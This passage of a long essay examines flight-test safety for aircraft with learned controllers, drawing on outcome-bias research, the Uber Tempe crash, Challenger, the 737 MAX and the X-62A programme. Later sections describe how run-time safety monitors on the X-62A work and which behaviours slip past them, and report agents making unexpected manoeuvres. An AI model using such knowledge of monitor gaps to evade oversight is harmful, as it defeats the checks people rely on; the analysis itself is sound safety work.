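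Participants who said that outcomes should not count were also biased by them, with a gap of 0.64 standard deviations (plausible range 0.21 to 1.08). A reviewer's sincere promise to ignore the safe landing therefore gives little protection against this bias.

Baron and Hershey told participants the odds so that the outcome would give them no new information about the risk. Someone who draws a card from a deck can learn about its mix of colours only if they don't already know it. The team with the climbing turn doesn't know the odds, so its safe outcome is weak evidence about them. The team would show outcome bias if it gave that outcome more weight than the calculation above allows.

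Pilots show the same bias. *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* (Dolan, 2019) describes a study in which Stephen Walmsley and Andrew Gilbey gave 142 pilots stories about a pilot who flew into doubtful weather without being qualified to fly on instruments. The pilot in the story either had an uneventful flight, entered cloud and turned back, or entered cloud and crashed. Participants rated the decision to take off as worse and riskier when the flight ended in a crash, although the conditions at take-off were the same. They judged the pilot who escaped from the cloud much like the one who never entered it.

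Walmsley and Gilbey also asked 62 other pilots to predict how three flights would end. Ten days later they revealed the endings and asked the pilots to recall their predictions. For flights that ended safely or in a crash, the pilots tended to remember rating that ending as more likely than they had at the time. A written, dated prediction guards against this hindsight bias.

### Commitment and deadlines

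Schedule pressure might work through escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing course of action, especially when one is responsible for it. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) reports controlled experiments in which senior executives showed a strong bias towards continuing with failing new products.

The evidence that people stick with a failing project because they were responsible for starting it is weaker. Barry Staw's 1976 experiment made the idea famous, but when Białek and colleagues (2021) tried to repeat it with 365 participants in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, they found no escalation. Participants invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reported partial support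 for Staw's result. A safety office therefore has more reason to worry that a team will misread a near miss than to assume that whoever started a test programme will cling to it.

These studies compare good outcomes with bad ones, or people who were responsible with people who were not. None compares people with and without a tight deadline, so readers have to infer the effect of a deadline from how it changes the decision.

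Suppose a hold costs $20,000 and would certainly prevent the loss of a $1 million aircraft. On money alone, holding is worthwhile if the chance of losing the aircraft is above 2%. If the hold would also trigger a $30,000 penalty for late delivery, the threshold rises to 5%. A team that honestly estimates the chance at 4% would be rational to hold if there were no penalty and to continue if there were one.

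Suppose the evidence supports a chance of 6%, but the safe ending makes it feel like 4%. The team still stops if there is no penalty, so its error does no harm, but with the penalty it flies when it should have stopped. A deadline can therefore make a bias dangerous without strengthening it. Outsiders would find it hard to tell this team from one that correctly weighed the risk against the penalty, because both decided to fly.

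### How flight-test crews described their trust

Research on flight-test crews working with an autonomous pilot is closer to the invented case than stories about surgeons are. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 200 hours of data from tests, between 2021 and 2023, of a two-seat aeroplane that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. Three test engineers and two test pilots watched cockpit videos and instrument recordings of flights they had worked on. They then estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much they had trusted the autopilot from moment to moment and how much trust they had needed to let it continue. Someone intervened when the needed trust exceeded the actual trust.

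The crew's trust in the autopilot did not always match the evidence. Just after lift-off, any sudden downward pitch raised the pilots' stress and made them distrust the autopilot, even if the movement was safe. During some manoeuvres to measure the aircraft's stability, they accepted larger and faster movements when flying by hand, although they knew that the autopilot had finer control. In cruise, where the autopilot flew more smoothly and precisely than the pilots, their trust slowly grew.

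If other crews behave similarly, the climbing turn came at a bad time, in the middle of a long series of good runs, when trust was probably high. Nobody was on board to feel it, so the team saw only a trace on a screen. With a pilot on board, the same movement might have ended the day's flying.

Wang and colleagues studied five people, far too few to support a general claim about test crews, and they don't make one. The participants reported their trust after they knew how each flight had ended, so hindsight bias may have affected their answers. Five of the seven researchers worked for Ribbit, the company developing the autopilot. They don't say whether the autopilot contained a learned model. The study is most useful as a source of ideas for a better one, in which crews would record their trust during the flight and some flights would contain a planned surprise.

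### From written scenarios to test teams

It is uncertain how well answers to a written scenario predict what a professional team would do. The main reason to think they do is that groups as different as students, NASA staff and pilots have given similar results. Walmsley warned against generalising from his sample of pilots, who mostly flew small aircraft and had limited experience, but PsyPost's *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* reports a separate study that found the bias in experienced pilots too.

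Records of real operations also give some support. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of anomalies on NASA's uncrewed missions from 1989 to 2010. NASA was better at recognising near misses, rather than passing them off as successes, when its leaders emphasised safety and the significance of the projects. This suggests that NASA staff sometimes made the same mistake at work that participants made in the experiment. *Modeling risk perception for mars rover supervisory control* compares how operators drove NASA's Mars Science Laboratory rover before and after they discovered damage to its wheels. The factors it identifies as sensitive to changes in perceived risk include how often they used autonomous driving. But wheel damage is a much clearer warning than a harmless turn, so this shows only that professionals respond when a problem is visible.

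The best reason for doubt comes from research on sunk costs, the money and effort already spent on a project. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* says the effect is well documented in surveys, but that evidence from actual behaviour is limited and inconsistent. The same could be true of the effect of near misses. A test team also has things that someone reading a scenario lacks, such as flight recordings, colleagues who may disagree and a written rule about stopping.

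But the team faces pressures that a scenario leaves out. Participants give their ratings privately and lose nothing by it, while an engineer who thinks the turn was a warning has to say so in front of people who want to fly tomorrow. SETP's *Flight Test in Complex Domain The Human Performance Challenge*, a talk by a retired US Navy captain, lists courage among the qualities of a good flight tester, meaning the willingness to make judgements from data even under pressure. This is an experienced tester's opinion, and the scenario experiments cannot test it because they measure whether people notice a warning, not whether they would report it. An anonymous survey could ask test staff how often they had kept a worry to themselves, but those who stay silent at work might also be the least likely to reply.

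### Remedies that researchers have tested

Telling people about their biases seems to have little effect. Gilbey said in The Independent's *Pilots 'very likely' to misjudge flying conditions due to irrational decisions* that he and his colleagues had tried several remedies, including explaining the biases to pilots, with "pretty much no effect at all". *Debiasing visual pilots' weather-related decision making* (2017) tested whether "considering the alternative" would make pilots less attached to their first estimate and less inclined to look only for confirming evidence. This also appears to have failed, even though the study had enough participants to detect a useful effect.

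There is better evidence for changing who makes the decision or who writes the stopping rule. Boulding and colleagues tested five aids with their executives. The most effective was having a new person make the decision, followed closely by a stopping rule set by an outside source, though neither removed the bias completely. Better information did not greatly reduce the bias. Neither did asking executives to write their own stopping rule at the launch, perhaps because it is hard to choose a good threshold in a complicated situation. Simonson and Staw had found more favourable results for self-written rules in an earlier experiment.

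This is a reason for a test team to have someone outside the programme set the criteria for a hold. An outsider cannot list behaviour that nobody has imagined, such as a climbing turn, but can require a hold for any result outside the predicted range. The benefit may not carry over in full, because the executives were deciding whether to drop a failing product, and a hold is a much smaller step.

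The result on new decision makers points to a weakness in the Air Force procedure, because the official who signs the restart is often the one who approved the original test. The independent safety officer is closer to being a new decision maker, but only when confirming the event. Replacing the decision maker once may not be enough either, since the replacement will no longer be new to the programme at later holds. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a record of attempts to replicate Staw's experiment, lists a 2022 study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt of whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation. It classes the outcome as mixed, and the first of the study's two experiments found no evidence of stability over time.

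Asking what would have happened with less luck is a promising remedy, but the evidence for it is indirect. The question encourages people to see a near miss as a disaster that almost happened, and people who saw near misses that way were more careful in experiments by Tinsley and colleagues. But the failure of "considering the alternative" is a reason not to rely on a general instruction to imagine something else. The team could instead ask a specific question by laying the recorded path of the turn over 1,000 points on the planned service routes and counting how often it meets a hillside. If it does so at 80 points, the safety officer can weigh a collision rate of 8% against the memory of a safe landing. The true rate would be higher if hills help to cause the turn.

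## Accidents that followed warning signs in testing

Experiments with written scenarios suggest that people misread near misses, but they cannot show how a whole organisation responds to a warning. Accident investigations can, because investigators obtain recordings and emails and can question the people involved. An organisation can fail to notice an odd result, or notice it and classify it as harmless. Someone may take the result seriously but not reach anyone with authority, or a person with authority may hear about it and proceed anyway. It helps to distinguish these failures because a remedy for one may not help with another.

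### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had added its own driving system to the car, a Volvo, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, used the car's logs to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

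| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
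| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever her classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object with no history of movement, although she was walking steadily across the road. Uber had also not designed the software to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from a person's observed movement, and only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

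The system reported no sensor or system fault during the trip. Brief misclassifications are normal in a system under development, and discarding an object's history might have done little harm if classifications had been stable. Together, they kept the system from recognising a moving person, which makes this a case of emergent behaviour.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to suppress braking for one second in such cases, to give the software time to check whether the danger was real or the operator time to take over. The company told investigators it was worried that false alarms could make the car manoeuvre violently for no reason. The car did not alert the operator when that second began. By the time it ended, a collision was unavoidable, and Uber had not designed the system to brake hard only to reduce the force of an impact. Instead, the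 car sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown, and it hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Removing the one-second delay alone might not have saved her. The software could increase its deceleration by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach the hardest braking that Uber allowed. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking immediately within this rate limit would have reduced the impact speed to somewhat over 30 mph. Uber later quadrupled the rate limit, which by the same calculation would have reduced the impact speed to between 20 and 25 mph.

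Better prediction would have helped more. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history and to allow for people crossing the road anywhere. When the company simulated the crash with a version from September 2018, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the pedestrian.

### The safeguards that Uber removed

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause.

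The NTSB said the contributing causes included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency. Automation complacency is people's tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails, so the risk grows as the machine improves.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then introduced a tablet that made recording easier, and it gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, still used two people.

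Uber's system also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever the car was driving itself, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. With its emergency braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors. Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard Volvo and a moving dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

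Uber had a technical or practical reason for each of these changes. But the case for suppressing braking depended on the operator being alert, and Uber had removed the colleague who might have noticed that the operator wasn't.

### What Uber knew before the crash

Uber knew that pedestrians crossed away from crosswalks, but it had not prepared its software for them. It had used motorised dummies to train its operators to watch for people crossing this way, and operators told investigators that they had encountered such pedestrians during tests. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times by the time of the crash.

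The constantly changing classifications would have been harder to notice. Operators could use the tablet to report unusual behaviour by the car, but during a drive it showed only the route and the car's movement. If the software changed its classification of a person who was not in the way, the car would probably have driven normally, so someone would have had to look for the problem in the logs.

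Uber's crash records gave little warning either. They list 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting Herzberg's death. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the test car, including 25 rear-end collisions. In one, the test car hit a bent post. In another, it hit a parked car after the operator had swerved to avoid oncoming traffic. In the remaining two, a passer-by vandalised a stationary car.

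The rear-end collisions may have happened because the cars braked when other drivers did not expect it, though such collisions are also common in ordinary traffic. If unexpected braking was the cause, the records would have given Uber a reason to reduce false alarms, which was why it suppressed braking.

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, emailed a much more direct warning to the head of the self-driving unit and six other executives and lawyers. The Information, a technology news site, published the email that December. Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents" and that one had been damaged nearly every other day in February, according to the BBC's *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident*. He described one incident in which another vehicle prevented a crash by swerving out of a test car's way, and another in which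 a test car drove along a sidewalk. The sidewalk incident happened in Pittsburgh, and Miller complained that the company "essentially ignored" it for days, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Self-driving Uber swerved onto Pittsburgh sidewalk just days before fatal crash* (2018).

Damage nearly every other day would mean about 14 cases in February alone, while Uber listed only 37 incidents in a year and a half. The gap may exist because Uber's list covers only autonomous driving, whereas Miller blamed the operators as well as the technology. Neither the sidewalk incident nor the swerve matches anything on the list, presumably because nobody hit anything, so a team that counts only collisions will miss its most useful near misses.

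Miller recommended cutting the fleet by up to 85%, stopping tests after every accident and reviewing even minor incidents immediately. According to a blog post by Packt, a technology publisher, he also wanted two people in every car, and when he pressed for an investigation of a near-crash in November 2017, someone told him that "incidents like that happen all of the time".

The email is good evidence that someone inside Uber was worried before the crash. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reports that Uber confirmed its internal safety review had covered the information in the email. The evidence that managers ignored earlier incidents is weaker, because it comes mainly from Miller. By the time the email became public, he was working for a start-up led by Anthony Levandowski, whom Uber had fired.

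### Who could have stopped the tests

Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division and no formal safety plan. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also acted as safety manager. The same person therefore had to run the tests and judge whether they were safe enough to continue.

The NTSB also found that Uber lacked the basic elements of a safety management system, a set of organisation-wide procedures for finding risks, controlling them and checking that the controls work. Between April 2017 and February 2018, while it was moving to one operator per car, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, but supervisors still checked the in-car video only occasionally, usually after someone had reported a problem. Uber treated each violation as individual misconduct. With such a system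 in place, a safety manager might have asked whether 18 violations meant that the company could not rely on operators as its main safeguard.

The NTSB does not identify anyone who weighed these warnings and decided to continue, and Uber's procedures did not require anyone to make that decision. Arizona required no application to test a car with a person inside, so the state did not provide an outside check. The NTSB named Arizona's insufficient oversight as another factor in the crash.

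Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed nine months later, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car. It kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay. Uber reported no increase in false alarms at the lower speed. It also set up a separate safety department and let any employee request a suspension of testing. The NTSB welcomed the changes, but Uber expected a complete safety management system to take four or five years.

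### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger was a conventional system, with a design that engineers had specified and could inspect. It broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traced the loss to a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber seals called O-rings failed to contain hot gas.

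NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had known about problems with the joint for years. Thiokol did not accept that early tests had revealed a serious flaw, and NASA did not accept its own engineers' view that the design was unacceptable. As the problems became more frequent and severe, NASA minimised them in briefings to management. The Commission concluded that managers first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

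The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, wrote in an appendix to its report on the Challenger accident that officials often accepted a risk because the shuttle had flown with it before and survived. The standards for approving a flight therefore gradually became less strict.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how engineers came to accept damage to the space shuttle's booster seals, a process she called the normalization of deviance. The engineers found damage they had not predicted, analysed it, decided the seals still had enough margin and formally accepted the risk. They then treated similar damage on the next flight as within the expected range. In Vaughan's account, nobody had to break a rule or knowingly risk the crew's lives, because each decision looked reasonable compared with the one before.

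A team testing a learned controller could easily do the same. After the first climbing turn, it might widen the range in its written prediction to include such turns. The next one would then count as expected, even if nobody had learned why the controller makes them. Any change to the prediction should therefore come with an explanation of why the behaviour occurs, not just the fact that it has occurred before.

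Vaughan's critics think her account is too kind to the managers. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that she put too much emphasis on culture and too little on power. The Rogers Commission's findings about the night before the launch support him. Thiokol first advised NASA in writing not to launch below 53°F, but its managers reversed that advice over its engineers' objections. Vaughan's theory explains well why the shuttle kept flying with damaged seals, but it is less convincing about the final decision, when managers overruled engineers who did not see the risk as normal.

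The officials who made the final decision to launch did not know about the recent problems with the seals, the written advice or the engineers' continuing objections. The Rogers Commission was surprised to discover that nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference where NASA and Thiokol discussed the cold, and that the team that made key decisions during the countdown did not include one. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, the Commission blamed managers at Marshall and Thiokol for failing to inform senior shuttle officials.

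### How far a Boeing simulator result travelled

The Boeing 737 MAX was another conventional system. Its flight-control function, MCAS, followed human-written rules and pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions. In two crashes that killed 346 people, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down (Fortune, 2020).

In 2012, early in the development of the 737 MAX, a Boeing test pilot unexpectedly took more than 10 seconds to respond when the flight-control software MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator. The pilot concluded that the result could be "catastrophic". In an email that November, one employee told another that "the reaction time was long" and asked about the hazard's rating.

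Boeing later assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. This helped it classify the failure as "major", a less severe category, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. Federal guidelines used the same figure, so Boeing could cite an accepted standard. One slow response shows that a safety assessment cannot assume pilots will always respond within four seconds, although it does not show how often they will be slower.

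The test result appeared in six internal Boeing reports over several years, according to CBS News, but Boeing never told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or its customers. At least four of the people who knew were authorised representatives, Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf and were supposed to connect the company with its regulator. AirInsight reported that congressional investigators found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In 2013, one of them agreed with a decision not to emphasise MCAS as a "new function", because Boeing feared higher costs and more demanding certification and training.

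Boeing then made MCAS more powerful and allowed it to operate in more flight conditions, without repeating its safety assessments for the new version. Because of these changes, the 2012 result probably understated the danger by the time the aircraft entered service.

These findings come mainly from the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democrats released in September 2020, according to Good Morning America. The report is more political than an NTSB investigation, but Boeing has acknowledged that its assumption about reaction times was wrong. The committee accepted that Boeing had no duty to disclose the simulator result, but called the company's silence "inconceivable and inexcusable", as Business Jet Traveler reported. Boeing and the FAA had both found the certification "compliant", to which the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, objected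 that "it was compliant and people died", according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*.

### Which remedy fits which failure

At Boeing, someone needed a duty to send the result to the FAA. A better form would not have helped much, because employees had already written the result down six times. A duty to report would have helped Uber less before Miller's email, because no one may have noticed that its software kept changing how it classified objects. To find this, engineers would have needed to predict how often an object's classification should change and then check the logs for exceptions.

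Neither measure would have been enough to prevent the Challenger accident. Thiokol's engineers had noticed the danger, classified it correctly and told their managers, who could have stopped the launch at a meeting. But the engineers had no way to go past those managers. If Thiokol's original advice had automatically put the launch on hold until a senior official had read it and spoken to the engineers, that official would have heard their objections even after Thiokol reversed its advice.

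The Air Force's procedure for unexpected test events comes close to this, because a suspicion is enough to stop a test and an independent safety officer becomes involved before it continues. The procedure might have forced a decision about Uber's car on the sidewalk. It would have been less useful against the gradual acceptance of damage on the shuttle, because an official can sign for each restart while accepting slightly more risk each time. A reviewer would have to compare the risk accepted in the latest approval with the risk accepted in the first to catch that.

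### How much these cases can prove

All three warnings look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched Challenger if they had known all the facts. That is plausible, but the Commission judged those facts after seven people had died. The officials would have heard them alongside other concerns, most of which never led to an accident.

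Documents written before an accident offer some protection against hindsight bias. Thiokol's written advice, the Boeing email and Miller's warning show that people were worried before they knew the outcome. They do not show that the warnings stood out at the time, because investigators searched the records knowing what had gone wrong, and a large engineering programme can produce thousands of worried emails about things that never happen.

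Looking only at failures can also hide a pattern. The Rogers Commission plotted the shuttle flights with damaged O-rings against temperature and found no clear trend, because damage had occurred on both warm and cool days. The trend was obvious when it added the flights without damage. All four flights with joints at 63°F or colder had damage, but only three of the 20 warmer ones did. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a one in 300 chance that the seven damaged flights included all four of the coldest.

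Studying only accidents leaves out the test programmes that ignored a warning sign and had no accident. Suppose 1,000 programmes each ignore one unexplained surprise, and ten of them later have a fatal accident because of it. Investigators will find an ignored warning in all ten cases, although 99% of the programmes that ignored one had no such accident. A 1% chance of killing someone may still be a good reason to stop. But a team deciding how long to hold its tests needs to know roughly how likely such an accident is, and it cannot tell from accident reports alone whether the chance is 0.01%, 1% or 50%.

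The same applies to the NTSB's findings about Uber's organisation. Simulations and track tests support its conclusions about braking, but no comparable test has shown whether a better safety culture would have prevented the crash. Other developers may have had similar weaknesses without killing anyone. When the NTSB wrote its report, 62 developers had permits to test in California, but only 16 companies had submitted the voluntary safety report that the federal government encouraged. These figures suggest that formal safety documents were far from universal, but they do not show how many developers lacked an internal safety plan.

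Researchers could fill some of this gap by taking a random sample of unexplained events from test logs, whatever their outcome, and tracing what happened afterwards. They could then compare programmes that stopped with programmes that carried on. Uber's operators' tablet records would have been a good place to start, because the operators made them before anyone knew which events would matter.

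## Test programmes for learned aircraft controllers and automated road vehicles

Investigators write long reports when a test programme kills someone, but programmes that encounter surprises and continue safely leave much less documentation. One of the better-documented examples is the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. The US Air Force Test Pilot School owns and operates the aircraft, which learned controllers have been flying since December 2022. The testers have publicly explained how they protect the aircraft, but have said much less about what the controllers did wrong.

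### From simulated opponents to a live target

The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 flights in the first campaign, from 1 to 16 December 2022. The agents, as these programmes call their learned controllers, fought simulated opponents, some at long range and some in dogfights. *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), an announcement by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lists four organisations that supplied agents. DARPA saved a year or more by skipping a planned intermediate stage with smaller aircraft and going straight to the full-size jet.

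According to an abstract in SFTE's *2023* (2023), the programme of a symposium for flight-test engineers, the team built up from an agent's first moments in control to a simulated dogfight within a single flight, then did the same with other agents. This kind of build-up catches faults that get worse as the task gets harder, but it gives little protection against a fault like the invented climbing turn, which appears once in 300 flights and has no obvious connection to difficulty.

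In September 2023 the agents flew against a real F-16 flown by a human pilot. The team started with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). If 1,200 mph was their closing speed, they would have closed that distance in about 1.1 seconds.

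In the autumn of 2025, a project called Have Remy tested the agents on dodging simulated missiles. Aerospace America reports about half a dozen flights with at least five agents, and The Aviationist quotes Lockheed Martin's figure of more than 100 test points. In April 2026, an agent used a live infrared sensor to chase a real aircraft, a T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights but not the number of attempts. Even if there were only 27 attempts, all independent, the rule of three would allow a failure rate of up to about 11% at 95% confidence.

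### The safety pilot and the safety trips

A safety pilot sits in the X-62A on every flight and can disconnect the agent. The aircraft also has a run-time monitor, which its crews call the safety trips. The monitor checks more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches one, the monitor disengages the agent, steadies the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. Engineers proved the system in the late 1990s, long before the aircraft carried a learned controller, and the school did not change it when the aircraft got more computing power in 2022.

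Keeping the monitor the same let the team change almost everything else. An official told the Air Force Research Laboratory that the team could fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly the new version within hours. Kohler reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights.

Each updated agent is a new system under test, so the team's case for flying it depends on the monitor and the pilot. This is a reasonable way to test an agent that changes overnight. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that all these flights counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying, even though the agents were "completely unproven".

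The monitor still needs time and altitude to work. Gray said that for a moment after a trip, things still look as if they are going badly, before they slowly improve. That delay is acceptable high above a desert, but beside a hillside the same trip might come too late. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the companies that supplied agents, gives a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet for the dogfights.

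Collision with other aircraft is a separate danger. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) mentions a 2015 test in which a conventional automatic controller flew this same aircraft towards another to join it in formation. An automatic collision-avoidance system was on board, but it only recorded when it would have acted, and the safety pilot was the main protection. Public accounts of the 2023 dogfights do not make clear how much the separation between the jets depended on the monitor and how much on the two pilots and the rules of the exercise.

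### What happened when an agent did something odd

Shield AI reports that during early flights, pilots noticed its agent closing in too aggressively before firing its simulated gun, though this did not cause an emergency. The pilots suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance, and engineers built it into the training. The company reports an immediate improvement in precision and safety on later flights, but it publishes no figures and does not say whether anyone checked if the retraining had caused new problems.

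For more serious behaviour, the programme had "knock-it-off" rules, named after the fighter pilots' term for calling off an engagement. These included the minimum altitude and a separation of at least 1,000 feet between aircraft. In Have Remy, the crew took over whenever an agent exceeded its safety parameters, and either landed or set up another run. Exceeding a limit was one of the planned ways for a run to end, along with dodging the missile and being hit by it.

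James Wang, a flight-test engineer on Have Remy, told Aerospace America about an agent that needed to turn left. A pilot would bank left and pull. The agent banked right and pushed, which also turns the aircraft left but lifted the crew out of their seats, and then it dived. This is the oddest published behaviour, but it apparently did not end the run. Pilots avoid this kind of manoeuvre partly because it is unpleasant, but training does not discourage an agent from using it unless the developers penalise it.

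The students had watched agents in a simulator before flying with them, but Wang's account does not make clear whether this agent had made the same turn there. If it had, the crew were surprised only because they had not thought about how the turn would feel. If it had not, something about the real aircraft changed the agent's behaviour, which would be a much better reason to stop and investigate.

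After the December 2022 flights, DARPA reported no major issues but "some differences" from simulation, which it did not describe. Shield AI also found that simulation and flight did not match exactly. One known gap was deliberate at first. *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the early simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe and that developers added them before live flights. According to The Aviationist, the Have Remy students gave feedback on software that measures how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation. Such software could serve the same purpose as a written prediction by flagging a strange turn even when the aircraft stays within every limit. Its usefulness depends on how large a difference triggers a flag, and Lockheed Martin's announcement gave no thresholds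 or results.

The most reassuring claims about the programme are hard to interpret. Officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the pilots never had to take control from the AI in the flights before the dogfights, and Kohler reports that nobody used the safety switch during the dogfights. But a safety trip disengages the agent without any action by the pilot, so both statements could be true even if the monitor had tripped many times. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) cites a DARPA video in which the agency claims that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. Shield AI wrote more cautiously that "near-zero" safety violations were a priority.

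A count of trips and knock-it-off calls for each agent would resolve this, but the Air Force has not released one. It has also withheld the results of the dogfights, citing national security. Secrecy about who won is understandable, but the reason for withholding how often an agent broke a minimum-altitude rule is less obvious, since other test teams could use that figure. None of the public accounts mentions a hold under the Air Force's rule for unexpected test events, so an outsider can't tell whether the team never needed one or did not announce it.

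### How a newer monitor works, and what it ignores

The safety trips switch the agent off, whereas a newer kind of monitor adjusts the agent's commands. The Test Pilot School flew one of these monitors on the X-62A in September 2024. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports the tests, in which a human pilot tried to break the limits on 14 test points over five flights.

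The monitor needs a backup manoeuvre, here a level 180-degree turn. It repeatedly calculates what would happen if the aircraft began that turn immediately. The smallest gap between the aircraft and any limit during the predicted turn is the safety margin, h. The monitor then mixes two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The weight λ equals e^(−βh), where h is the margin and β sets how early the monitor starts to act. If β is 1, a margin of 3 makes λ 0.05, so the pilot has almost full control. With a margin of 1, the backup turn gets 37% of the weight. When no margin is left, λ is 1 and the backup turn takes over completely. The pilot feels a gradual loss of authority near the limit and none elsewhere.

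Singletary and colleagues prove that an aircraft that starts with a positive margin will never cross a limit, provided that it behaves as their equations predict. In flight, the monitor held the aircraft between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly through both. To limit the force on the crew, the team used a simpler method and capped the command at 4 g. The measured force exceeded that limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft did not respond exactly as the equations assume. The researchers counted every test point as a success, which is fair for an overshoot of this size, but the proof did not strictly hold in the air.

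The equations leave out wind and treat the aircraft as a single point. The backup turn also assumes that the aircraft is upright, but in Have Remy an agent's expected way to dodge a missile was often to roll through 180 degrees and pull. To supervise those agents, the monitor would need a different backup manoeuvre, or at least a way to roll upright first. The flights also provide little evidence of how a learned controller would react to the blending. If the controller had been trained without the monitor, the aircraft would suddenly respond to its commands in unfamiliar ways when close to a limit. Hobbs and colleagues point out that developers can include the monitor in training, which might help.

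This monitor checked only altitude, horizontal position and g-force. The invented climbing turn would pass through it unchanged unless the aircraft came near the ceiling or the edge of its permitted area. Singletary and colleagues set a lower limit of 0.2 g, so the monitor would have blocked the push in the Have Remy turn. A limit chosen before the flight can therefore determine whether the crew experiences an unexpected manoeuvre or the monitor stops the command before it reaches the control surfaces.

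Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the school tested further safety rules in April 2026, intended to keep aircraft within user-set limits. The school ran these tests alongside the intercepts, under what Kohler calls compressed timelines. More rules will catch more unexpected behaviour, but only the kinds that someone has thought to measure.

### Looking for gaps before the flight

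System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a way to search for such gaps. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it for systems that can cause an accident even though every part works as designed. McCafferty and Bumgardner, in *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator*, describe its four steps:

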